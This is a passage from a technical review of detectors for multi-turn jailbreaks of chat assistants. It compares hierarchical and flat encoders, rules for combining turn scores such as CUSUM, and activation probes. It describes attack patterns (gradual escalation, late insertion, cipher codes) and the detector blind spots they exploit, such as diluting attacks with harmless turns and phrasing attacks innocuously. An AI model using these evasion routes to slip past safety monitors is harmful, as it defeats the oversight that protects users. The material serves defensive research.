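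If 80 of the 500 jailbreaks and 5 of the 500 safe conversations reached turn 21, the ratio would be 16 even if the detector treated both kinds the same. Hu and colleagues don't say how they handled missing turns or how many conversations reached each turn. Almost half of the safe conversations in the full test set come from sources whose conversations have at most 14 turns, but so do many of the jailbreaks.

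Conversation length explains the self-attention results quite well. If a conversation has seven turns after the software drops the final reply, and the conversation token spreads its attention evenly over itself and those turns, the first three turns receive $3/8 = 37.5\%$. The apparent concentration on early turns in safe conversations may therefore be little more than even attention in short conversations.

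Length alone is a poor explanation for the 16-fold ratio in cross-attention, though. The factor $\pi_J(t)/\pi_S(t)$ is the same for both kinds of attention, and the self-attention ratio never exceeds 2.7. The detector keeps at most 24 turns, so all conversations that reach turn 21 are about equally long, and there is no obvious reason why self-attention to that turn would be higher in the safe ones. If conversation counts contribute a factor of at most about 2.7, a roughly sixfold difference in cross-attention remains. If the averages exclude missing turns, counts would not directly explain any of the ratio, but the average for safe conversations might come from very few examples.

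Even if the difference is real, the detector may not be recognising escalation. A detector that only finds harmful words would also attend to late user turns in the sudden-insertion attacks. Or the detector may attend mostly to the last message it receives, which is normally an odd-numbered user turn because the software drops the final reply.

Comparing conversations with the same number of turns would remove the effect of length. Separating gradual attacks from sudden ones would also help, because an escalation detector should spread its attention over several turns of a gradual attack, while a detector that finds harmful words should concentrate on the inserted message in a sudden one.

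### Do the weights explain the verdict?

Even with length matched, attention weights might not show why the detector reached its verdict. Researchers have argued about this since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. The paper also found that replacing a trained model's attention weights with very different ones could leave its prediction almost unchanged.

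Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that those substitute weights were artificial because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text instead of training a model to produce them. They proposed first checking whether a task needs attention by training a version with equal weights. On three of their six tasks, equal weights made little or no difference. Hu and colleagues' mean-pooling version is a similar check, and its large drop in recall suggests that their conversation module helps detect jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that a high weight identifies the turn responsible for a verdict.

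Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied hierarchical classifiers that weight words and sentences. When they set the highest sentence weight to zero and rescaled the others, the classification stayed the same for roughly 85 to 91% of documents, depending on the data set. One likely reason is that several sentences carried the same evidence. Gradual escalation could likewise spread evidence across turns, so a test on jailbreaks should remove groups of turns as well as single ones. In their review of the dispute, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish explanations that look sensible to people from those that match how the model works, and argue that only intervening in the model can establish the second kind.

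The simplest intervention on Hu and colleagues' detector is to replace a highly weighted turn with neutral text and measure how far $p(C)$ falls. It should fall further than when a randomly chosen turn of similar length is replaced.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, used interventions of this kind to train another hierarchical attention detector. They replaced individual user turns or phrases with neutral text, generated the assistant's replies again, and labelled a passage as strong evidence if the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40. They used these labels to train the detector to locate evidence, through outputs separate from its safety verdict. In one data set, deleting the passages the detector ranked highest, up to 15% of the user's words, changed Llama Guard's verdict from unsafe to safe in 50.6% of conversations. Deleting random passages did so in 17.7%,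 and deleting words that merely looked risky did so in 7.2%. Some versions of their model were better at detecting unsafe conversations but substantially worse at locating the evidence.

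## Does a hierarchy beat a flat model trained on the same data?

Hu and colleagues never trained a flat encoder on the full text of their 98,626 conversations, so it's unknown whether one would have matched their detector. They ruled it out because it would take too much computation, since every token in an ordinary flat model attends to every other token. A trained flat encoder would have combined training on this data with the ability to relate turns to one another. The mean-pooling version had only the training, and most of the general models had only the ability to relate turns.

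The available evidence comes from other kinds of long text, mostly court cases, hospital records and online arguments. On these texts, hierarchical and flat models usually score within a point or two of each other, and either can score higher.

### From sentences to segments

The hierarchical design predates today's chat assistants. Hierarchical Attention Networks (Yang et al., 2016) use learned attention weights to combine the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and then the sentence vectors into a document vector. Researchers built similar models for dialogue out of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. CRAFT (2019) encodes each comment in an online discussion, then the sequence of comments, and forecasts whether the discussion will turn hostile.

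After Google released the encoder BERT in 2018, researchers began using it as the lower level of hierarchical models. BERT had already learned a lot about language from unlabelled text but could process only 512 tokens at a time, so they ran it on each piece of a document and added a second transformer on top. A 2019 model of this kind outperformed a flat BERT on court cases, but the flat BERT was given only truncated documents, so the hierarchical model may have done better simply because it processed more text.

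The upper level of these models started from random parameters. In *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification*, Chalkidis, Dai and colleagues (2022) instead pre-trained both levels together by hiding words and having the model predict them. They also spread the layers that connect segments throughout the network, whereas earlier models had put them all at the top. Hu and colleagues' detector follows the earlier pattern of a pre-trained encoder below a new module, and adds cross-attention to the individual tokens.

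### Small differences on long documents

Most of these studies use Longformer as the flat model, a 2020 encoder that reads up to 4,096 tokens. Most tokens attend only to their neighbours within a window, while a few global tokens exchange information with the whole text. Longformer therefore needs much less compute than a model with full attention, but it is also a weaker stand-in for the flat detector that Hu and colleagues left out.

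Chalkidis and colleagues compared a hierarchical model with a closely matched flat one. Both started from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, and went through the same further pre-training. Both read up to 4,096 tokens and had about 150 million parameters. The hierarchical model's segments and the flat model's windows were both 128 tokens long. The table gives their test scores in percent, and the last column gives the scores of the original Longformer, which uses a wider window.

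| Task | Flat, 128-token window | Hierarchy, new upper layers | Hierarchy, fully pre-trained | Flat, 512-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign diagnosis groups to hospital summaries | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Check a statement against a contract | 70.1 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| Identify the rights at issue in a court case | 78.6 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| Label the argument in each paragraph of a case | 66.7 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
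| Answer multiple-choice questions on a long text | 38.8 | 25.1 | 39.2 | not reported |

On four of the five tasks, the fully pre-trained hierarchy beat the matched flat model by two points or less. Some of these gaps could be chance. The contract test has 1,037 examples, so each score on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 16-point gap on labelling paragraphs is much too large to be chance, but widening the flat model's window removed most of it. The narrow window seems to have been the main problem, perhaps because 128 tokens often cover only part of a paragraph.

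The hierarchy had a clearer advantage in speed. On document classification, it took 43% less time to train and 22% less time to run than the matched Longformer.

In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) repeated each experiment with five random seeds and included models limited to 512 input tokens.

| Data | First 512 tokens only | Longformer, 4,096 tokens | Hierarchy, 4,096 tokens |
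|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries (F1) | 56.1 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Court cases (F1) | 73.5 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Newsgroup posts (accuracy) | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Partisan news articles (accuracy) | 92.9 | 97.9 | 95.4 |

Input length affected scores far more than architecture did. On hospital summaries, the longer input raised the score by about 12 points and the hierarchy by about one. That one-point gain is probably real, since scores varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 between runs. Longformer's lead on partisan news is weaker evidence, because the test set has only 65 articles and the lead amounts to fewer than two of them. The hierarchy also needed less memory in training, using 8.4 gigabytes against 12.8 when segments or windows were 128 tokens long.

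These two studies share three authors and draw on the same hospital and court records, so they aren't fully independent. They also predate encoders such as ModernBERT, which appeared in late 2024 and accepts up to 8,192 tokens. A flat encoder like this could process most of the conversations in Hu and colleagues' test without splitting them.

A flat model can compete with a hierarchy while reading much less text. In *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention*, Lukasik, Dadachev and colleagues (2020) trained models to find the section breaks in Wikipedia articles. Their hierarchical BERT read up to 128 sentences and reached an F1 score of 66.5. A flat BERT that saw only 255 tokens on each side of a possible break reached 67.1, but it used the large version of BERT and the hierarchy used the smaller one. With the smaller version and 128 tokens on each side, the flat model scored 64.0. The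 results show that nearby text is often enough for this task, but not that the flat design is better.

### Where the segments exchange information

In the older, stacked layout, the lower encoder finishes processing each segment before any information passes between segments. Chalkidis and colleagues' best layout interleaves the two steps. After every three layers that work within segments, one layer lets the segments' summary tokens attend to one another. In the next within-segment layer, ordinary words attend to their segment's updated summary token. Information from elsewhere in the document can therefore change how the model represents individual words, which can't happen in the lower level of a stacked model.

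In a comparison of layouts, small models had to choose which of five candidates filled the gap left by a hidden segment of a document. The interleaved model chose correctly 89.6% of the time and the stacked model 49.1%. A model that connected segments only in its early layers scored 79.2%, one that connected them only in its later layers scored 84.2%, and a small Longformer scored 87.9%. The stacked model's upper layers also had no pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its deficit came from the layout.

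In the larger models, the stacked design caught up on every task except the multiple-choice questions, where it scored 25.1%, about what guessing among four answers would give. These questions require a model to relate the exact content of the question and the answer to a passage somewhere in a long text. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that the stacked model made these connections too late and had to learn to make them from the task's own training data, which had only 2,523 questions.

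Hu and colleagues' detector has the same stacked layout and an upper level that wasn't pre-trained, so the failure on multiple-choice questions is a reason to test it on attacks that depend on exact wording. That failure doesn't mean the detector would fail too, because it was trained on about 39 times as many examples and its cross-attention can still access the words.

In one pre-training test, Longformer was slightly better at predicting hidden words, with a loss of 1.47 against 1.54 for the interleaved hierarchy. In another, the interleaved hierarchy was better at putting shuffled segments back in order, with an average error of 4.35 positions against Longformer's 4.88, and the stacked hierarchy was nearly as good, at 4.40. Recognising gradual escalation also requires some sense of how pieces of text follow one another, so the ordering result is mildly encouraging for Hu and colleagues'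 design.

### Where to cut the text

The best segment length depends on the data. On the hospital summaries, Dai and colleagues' hierarchy did best with short segments, and its F1 fell from 68.0 with 128 tokens to 66.7 with 512. On the court cases, F1 rose from 79.7 with 64 tokens to 81.7 with 512. Perhaps a few words are enough to identify a diagnosis, while a legal complaint takes longer to describe.

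Splitting a text can separate a phrase from the words that explain it, so Dai and colleagues overlapped adjacent segments by up to a quarter of their length. The overlap raised F1 by 0.8 points on both data sets with 64-token segments. With 512-token segments, it helped on the hospital summaries but not on the court cases.

Message boundaries may not be the best places to split a conversation for encoding, although they seem like a natural choice. When Dai and colleagues split documents at paragraph boundaries instead of at even intervals, F1 fell from 68.5 to 62.9 on the hospital summaries and from 81.2 to 80.1 on the court cases. Part of the reason is that short paragraphs leave unused space in their segments, so less text fits within the same total limit. Doubling the limit removed the loss on the court cases but recovered only a little over half of it on the hospital summaries.

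Hu and colleagues' detector also wastes space on short messages, because a five-word request takes up a whole 256-token slot. A flat encoder with the same total budget could use that space for a longer message. It can also preserve the boundaries between turns, as *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (2021) did by inserting separator tokens in the input to a flat BERT.

Turns in a conversation may still be better units than paragraphs, because each has a single author and often answers the one before. Overlap might help here too, since a turn encoder that also received the end of the previous message could interpret a request such as "make it sound more official" together with the text it refers to.

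### Conversations that turn hostile

The closest dialogue task to jailbreak detection is forecasting whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. The model reads only the civil messages that come first, so it has to predict from how the conversation develops. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) ran the best-matched comparison of flat and hierarchical models. They trained a flat RoBERTa-Large and a hierarchy that applies the same RoBERTa-Large to each message, then relates the messages with a two-layer transformer.

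The data come from discussions between Wikipedia editors, debates on Reddit and technical discussions on GitHub. The scores below are averages over several training-set sizes, starting at 300 conversations, and five random seeds. Macro F1 is measured at a fixed threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds and so measures how well a model ranks conversations by risk.

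| Data | Macro F1, flat | Macro F1, hierarchy | AUPRC, flat | AUPRC, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 61.8 | 61.0 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| Reddit | 65.1 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| GitHub | 71.1 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

The hierarchy ranked conversations slightly better on all three data sets, but the flat model had the higher F1 score on all three. The only gap larger than the variation between seeds is the flat model's 4.6-point lead in F1 on GitHub, the smallest data set. The hierarchy's ranking there was no worse, so its threshold is probably the cause. The researchers chose thresholds on validation sets, and GitHub's has only about 180 conversations. An operator also has to choose a threshold, so a good ranking alone isn't enough.

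The hierarchy didn't generalize better to new kinds of conversation either. Yuan and colleagues trained each model on one data set and tested it on another, in all six combinations. The flat model had the higher F1 score in four of them and the higher AUPRC in four.

Adding a second training task helped more. Yuan and colleagues had a language model label what each message does, such as criticising or complaining, and trained the hierarchy to predict these labels as well. AUPRC rose from 58.5 to 66.8 on GitHub, by 1.5 points on Wikipedia and by 1.0 point on Reddit. However, when they trained on all 11,802 Reddit conversations, the plain flat model slightly outperformed even this version.

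A similar approach might work for jailbreaks, where single turns are hard to label as harmful or harmless. An annotator can mark that a message repeats a refused request without deciding whether the message is part of an attack.

Earlier comparisons on this task are weaker evidence about the effect of hierarchy because the encoders also differ. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 19,578 Reddit conversations. CRAFT, the only hierarchical model, came last at 62.8% accuracy. Flat encoders from the BERT family scored between 65.3% and 68.9%, and flat language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 70.0% and 71.0%. But CRAFT is a small recurrent network with far less pre-training, and it reads only the first 80 tokens of each message.

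In *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, Yuan and Singh (2023) report the opposite result, with a hierarchical transformer achieving a higher F1 than a flat model. But their hierarchy used RoBERTa, while their flat model used BERT. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, replacing BERT with RoBERTa in a flat model of the same size raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the better encoder could explain much of the improvement.

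Hostility forecasting may also penalize models too little for ignoring context. Tran and colleagues built versions of their best models that couldn't process the earlier conversation, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. If the earlier messages add so little, two ways of relating them can't differ much in accuracy. The choice of design could matter more for jailbreaks, since replacing the conversation module with mean pooling lowered accuracy by 7.9 points in Hu and colleagues' test.

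### When separate encoding should help

Separate encoding should help most when the evidence is in one part of a long text, as with a sudden late insertion. The paragraph-labelling results fit this, although the wide-window Longformer came within about two points of the hierarchy.

There is less evidence that a hierarchy needs fewer training examples. Splitting a conversation into turns gives the model some structure that it would otherwise have to learn, but a new upper level has to be trained from scratch. The stacked model in Chalkidis and colleagues' study failed on the task with 2,523 training questions. On a collection of 450 training documents, Lukasik and colleagues' hierarchy worked well only after they had pre-trained both levels. When training data is limited, a hierarchy therefore seems to have an advantage only if its upper level is pre-trained or has extra labels to learn from.

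Encoding each turn separately should do worst when the meaning of one message depends on exact words several turns earlier. Suppose the user in the bank conversation asks the assistant to "drop the last line" of the sample. The request is harmless if that line is a signature, but it is part of the attack if the line identifies the message as a training exercise. The turn encoder has to represent the request without access to that line.

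Cipher attacks are harder still. A user may define a code in the first message and use it in the ninth. The turn encoder processes the ninth message without the key, so its vectors represent the ordinary meanings of the code words. The conversation module would then have to do the decoding in its four layers.

### An experiment that would settle it

A matched experiment should vary only the layer at which turns begin to exchange information. One way is to give every version the same encoder, and so the same number of parameters, but restrict attention in the lowest $k$ layers so that a token can attend only to tokens in its own turn. In the remaining layers, it could attend to the whole conversation. With $k = 0$, this is a flat model. In a 12-layer encoder, $k = 8$ leaves four layers for relating turns, as in Hu and colleagues' detector. Training versions with $k = 0$, 4, 8 and 10 would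 show whether separating the turns helps and, if so, for how many layers it is best to do so.

The experiment should also include Hu and colleagues' original architecture and an interleaved one, built on the same encoder. Multilingual E5 would need changes to serve as that encoder, because it accepts only 512 tokens. ModernBERT can fit 24 turns of 256 tokens, but it was trained mainly on English, so the test would have to leave out other languages.

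Every version should receive the same text from the same 98,626 conversations, with the same role markers and the final assistant turn removed. The researchers should spend equal effort tuning each design, because Dai and colleagues found that Longformer works well with its default settings while hierarchies may need careful adjustment. The researchers should also train each version with at least five random seeds, and repeat the experiment with about 1,000 and 10,000 conversations to see which design needs less data.

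Researchers comparing the two models should test them on sources kept entirely out of training, as Fomin did. They should set each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate on separate validation data, then compare recall for each attack pattern. If a pattern has few examples, only a large difference in recall will be distinguishable from chance. With 469 reformatting attacks and recall near 92%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.8 points if their errors are independent, so a gap below about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

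Two more test sets would check the predictions about when each design should do better. The first would add increasing numbers of harmless turns to the same attacks. If separate encoding protects against dilution, the hierarchy's recall should fall more slowly than the flat model's as $k$ increases. The second would pair conversations that end with the same request but differ in a few words of an earlier turn, so that one is an attack and the other isn't. Here the flat model should do better, and its lead should grow with the number of turns between those words and the request.

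If the results resemble those for documents and online arguments, the flat and hierarchical models will score within a point or two of each other overall. That difference would be small compared with the 11 F1 points separating Hu and colleagues' full detector from mean pooling, so the choice between the two designs would depend mainly on cost.

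## Can simple rules over turn scores do as well?

An operator could also save resources with a simpler method than either design, scoring each turn separately and combining the scores with a fixed rule, such as taking the highest. This needs no conversation module and no training on whole conversations. The mean-pooling version of Hu and colleagues' detector works roughly this way, with a trained turn encoder, and it caught about three-quarters of the jailbreaks. It averages over the turns, which is probably not the best rule.

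### Mean, maximum and running total

Suppose a turn-level classifier gives five user messages the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and that ordinary messages score about 0.1. The mean is 0.36 and the maximum is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 on either one doesn't flag the conversation, although the scores rise at every turn.

Giving later turns more weight helps only a little. If the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last, the mean becomes 0.40. No choice of weights $w_t \ge 0$ can raise it above 0.6, because

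$$\frac{\sum_t w_t s_t}{\sum_t w_t} \le \frac{\sum_t w_t \max_j s_j}{\sum_t w_t} = \max_j s_j.$$

The limit also applies to learned attention weights if the network uses them only to average separate turn scores. If each of an attacker's messages scores 0.5, the weighted mean is 0.5 after four messages and still 0.5 after forty.

An accumulating rule adds the evidence up instead. Yan and colleagues use CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. They convert each risk score $r_t$ to log-odds, $\Lambda_t = \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$, and compute

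$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa), \qquad G_0 = 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The alarm sounds when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $A$. An ordinary turn adds roughly nothing. The total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless opening doesn't build up credit that would offset a later attack.

If $\kappa$ is the log-odds of 0.1, about −2.20, the running totals after the five messages are 0, 0.81, 2.60, 4.80 and 7.40. With $A = 5$, the alarm sounds at the fifth message. The next table compares this conversation with one that has a single high score.

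| Rule | Scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| CUSUM | 7.40 | 4.39 |

At these thresholds, the maximum catches only the single high score and CUSUM catches only the gradual rise. Lowering $A$ to 4 would let CUSUM catch both, but it would also flag any conversation with two messages that score 0.5, which also total 4.39.

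Yan and colleagues point out that CUSUM provably minimises the delay in detecting a change for a given rate of false alarms. The standard proof assumes independent measurements with known distributions before and after the change, and messages in a conversation don't meet those assumptions. A fraud trainer whose messages all score 0.3 would set off the alarm with the fourth, because each message adds about 1.35 to the total.

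The maximum has its own problem with false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 21\%.$$

To keep the false-positive rate for the whole conversation at 1%, an operator would have to cut the rate per turn to about 0.04%, and the stricter threshold would miss more attacks. Real errors cluster, because a classifier that misjudges one of the trainer's messages will probably misjudge others, so the true rate for the conversation should usually be below 21%.

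Repeated attempts also give a classifier more chances to catch an attack. A classifier with an independent 30% chance of flagging each of five harmful messages would flag at least one 83% of the time. Using the maximum score can therefore make a persistent attacker easier to catch, but only if the scores vary enough for one of them to cross the threshold.

These rules have more chances to raise an alarm in longer conversations, so they can look excellent on a test where the attacks are longer than the harmless conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes an accumulating risk score and tests it on the CoSafe dataset. Both this score and the maximum turn score had an AUC of at least 0.9999. But the attacks had three turns and the harmless conversations had one, so counting turns would have separated them perfectly. The researchers tell readers not to cite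 this as the paper's main result.

### Counting suspicious phrases

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a rule for software that sits between an application and a language model and has to decide without calling another model. The software searches each user message for phrases in several categories. An attempt to switch the model into a different role adds 0.5 to the message's score, for example, and a claim that someone in authority has given permission adds 0.3. The score $s_i$ can't exceed 1. For a conversation of $n$ turns, the total is

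$$S = \max_i s_i + \rho\,\frac{m}{n} + \delta\,\max(0, k-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r,$$

where $m$ is the number of turns with at least one match and $k$ is the number of different categories matched. Corll sets $\rho = 0.45$ and $\delta = 0.15$. The bonus $\beta_e$ is 0.2 when scores have risen over at least three turns in a row, and $\beta_r$ is 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Otherwise both are zero. The software caps $S$ at 1 and blocks the conversation if it reaches 0.7.

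Take four turns with scores 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5 from two categories. The total is

$$0.5 + 0.45 \times \tfrac{2}{4} + 0.15 = 0.875,$$

so the software blocks the conversation. The mean is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.5, so neither would have reached 0.7. Four turns that all score 0.5 in one category total 0.95. If only one of the four did, the total would be about 0.61 and the software would let the conversation through.

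This formula works only if ordinary text scores exactly zero, as it does with phrase matching. A neural classifier gives every message some positive score, so $m/n$ would always be 1 and every conversation would gain 0.45. To use the formula with a neural classifier, an operator would need an additional cutoff for what counts as a match.

Corll tested the rule on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations, for an F1 score of 0.859. The false positive rate is more convincing than the detection rate because 10,000 of the harmless conversations are real exchanges from WildChat. However, Corll kept only conversations in which every turn was marked non-toxic, so real traffic might produce more false alarms. The false alarms included role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI systems can do.

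The recall figure is less informative because of how Corll made the attacks. No public collection of multi-turn attacks with this kind of phrasing existed, so Corll extracted 5,529 sentences from the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of single prompts, and combined them into 579 conversations. The sentences belong to four of the categories that the software searches for, so most attack turns contain the kind of phrase that the rule detects. The test mainly measures whether the formula adds these matches up to at least 0.7. A person who spreads a request over several messages has no particular reason to use such phrases.

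Corll also tried the rule on two collections of attacks in innocuous language, SafeMTData and Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and it caught none of them. Corll considers these attacks outside the rule's scope and leaves them out of the main results, which is fair for a filter that is one layer among several. But detecting gradual escalation in innocuous language is one of the main reasons to build conversation-level detectors, and no formula for combining turn scores can detect it when every turn scores zero.

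### Why recall jumps

When Corll raised the persistence factor $\rho$ from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the FPR rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition, but it follows from the scoring arithmetic. Two of the categories add 0.3 to a message's score. If every turn of an attack matches one of these categories and no others, the attack's total score is $0.3 + \rho$. This total is 0.675 when $\rho = 0.375$ and exactly 0.7, the threshold, when $\rho = 0.4$, so all such attacks cross the threshold together. The rise in recall corresponds to about 73 of the 588 attacks.

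The size of the jump therefore depends on how many attacks of this kind Corll composed. In real traffic, where attackers mix phrases and harmless remarks in varying proportions, recall would probably rise more gradually, and 0.45 might not be the best setting.

Corll reports tuning the settings on separate validation data. But the graph of the tuning results lists 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the same numbers as in the final test, and recall, FPR and F1 at $\rho = 0.45$ are identical to the final results. This may be a labelling mistake in the graph. If it isn't, Corll tuned the rule on the test set and the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

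The formula also has a dilution problem. Fifteen of the 54 missed attacks are escalating attacks with harmless opening turns, which lower the share $m/n$. Corll composed 100 attacks of this type, so the rule missed 15% of them. As harmless turns accumulate around a fixed number of suspicious ones, the persistence term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the maximum and any bonuses in the score.

### One suspicious turn, two labels

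Corll's harmless conversations include 60 in which one suspicious sentence from WildJailbreak appears among three or four ordinary turns. The rule lets all 60 through, and Corll counts this as a success. Hu and colleagues label similarly structured conversations as jailbreaks. Their test has 729 in which a single adversarial message appears late in an ordinary conversation, about 12% of all its jailbreaks. A detector that always ignored an isolated suspicious turn would miss all 729.

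Part of the conflict comes from what the isolated turn contains. A sentence that asks the model to play a role can be harmless once separated from the harmful request it came with, while Hu and colleagues' inserted messages are meant to be attacks in themselves. Corll's rule is also supposed to work alongside a filter that checks single messages and would catch one that is dangerous by itself, but Corll switched that filter off for the test.

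The two recall figures, 90.8% and 92.1%, mean quite different things even though they are close. Training a detector on both data sets without resolving the conflict would also teach it opposite answers to nearly the same question.

### Scoring a long text in pieces

Phrase matching is a weak way to score text, so a better test of simple rules would use a strong classifier. Chen and colleagues do this in chunked detection, their remedy for dilution. They split a text into pieces of $W$ words, run a guard model on each piece, and flag the text if the model flags any piece. This is the maximum rule applied to pieces of equal length instead of turns.

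The next table gives averages over six guard models, in percent. The F1 scores treat unsafe text as the class to find.

| Length of text in words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, whole text | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| F1, pieces of 128 words | 81.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| F1, pieces of 512 words | 81.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| FPR, pieces of 128 words | 17.8 | 24.9 | 35.2 | 57.7 |
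| FPR, pieces of 512 words | 14.2 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 34.9 |

Splitting the text into pieces almost stops F1 from falling as the text gets longer, but false alarms increase with the number of pieces. With 64-word pieces, the false positive rate (FPR) reached 75.5% at the greatest length, where the guard judged 512 pieces. F1 understates this problem because 58% of the test inputs are unsafe. In real traffic, where harmful text is rare, even an FPR of 35% would make the guard unusable for blocking.

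If errors were independent, false alarms on only about 0.2% of the added 64-word pieces would produce this growth. Several guards had already judged the filler safe, so ordinary chat might cause more false alarms than the filler did.

Chen and colleagues recommend a version that limits the damage by choosing the piece size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply. It can also leave a text whole, and it keeps any "unsafe" verdict the guard gives on the whole text. On their main test, this raised average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but the share of safe texts that the guards correctly passed fell from 83.1% to 70.6%. The guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as before for texts of 256 words and 2.9 times as many for texts of 32,768 words.

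The benefit depends heavily on the guard. Averaged over five tests, the main score rose by about 40 points for two of NVIDIA's guards and by 26 for Llama Guard 3, but by only 1.8 for Qwen3Guard, and it fell by 0.1 for PolyGuard. Those last two already handled long text better. With real chats as filler, average F1 rose from 47.0 to 71.0, so the method also works with filler other than encyclopedia text.

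Two of the five tests use long attacks. One puts a long series of harmful examples before the target question, and average recall on it rose from 73.6% to 100%. The other hides a harmful instruction in harmless machine-written text, and average recall rose from 65.0% to 81.3%. Both tests contain only attacks, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

A 128-word piece is about 170 tokens, shorter than the average turn in Hu and colleagues' test. Chunked detection with pieces this small is therefore similar to a turn-level classifier, but it may also separate a request from the words that explain it. It should detect sudden insertions well and split tasks badly.

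Chen and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the text whole. They sharpened the softmax in the attention heads that focus most consistently on harmful passages, so that they concentrate on fewer tokens. This raised average F1 on the main test to 76.4, a smaller gain than chunking gave. But the false positive rate rose only from 16.9% to 21.9%, compared with 29.4% for chunking. Leaving the text whole also lets the guard compare distant parts of it, although these tests don't require that.

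### Pooling scores inside the assistant's own model

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. Activations are the vectors that the model computes for each token while it processes a conversation, so an operator who runs the assistant already has them. A simple probe multiplies the vector $a_j$ of token $j$ by learned weights $\theta$ to get a score $\theta^\top a_j$, and then needs a rule for combining the scores of thousands of tokens. The common options are close relatives of the rules for turns:

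- Mean pooling averages all the token scores.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, $\sum_j \alpha_j\,(\theta_v^\top a_j)$. The weights $\alpha_j$ are a softmax of a second set of scores, $\theta_q^\top a_j$.
- MultiMax uses several heads, each with its own learned weights. It takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up.
- Rolling-window pooling averages the scores within every short run of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

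Unlike turn scores, these token scores can reflect earlier turns. The assistant's model computes each token's vector using everything before it, so the vector for a word in turn 11 can contain information about turn 9. A probe can therefore detect a relation between turns using a simple rule, if the model represents the relation and the probe has learned to recognise it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had to detect conversations where the model's output could have serious consequences, including ordinary medical questions as well as harmful requests. The three best rules were attention pooling, mean pooling and a variant that weights tokens by their own scores, with only small differences between them. The maximum and rolling windows usually did worse, and using only the last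 token did worst.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the maximum did worse because it depends on one token, while a conversation's stakes often depend on all of its text. Their best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They also found that placing a harmful request inside a harmless one could lower the probe's score. In one example, the probe gave a high score to a word for a dangerous device but put most of its attention on words about research, and it classified the text as low-stakes. Attention pooling can therefore give too much weight to text that makes a request look legitimate.

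Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short texts and tested them on much longer ones. The harmless long inputs were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes the highest value reached by an exponential average that halves the influence of earlier tokens at every step. The last row gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the text.

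| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
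| Exponential average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

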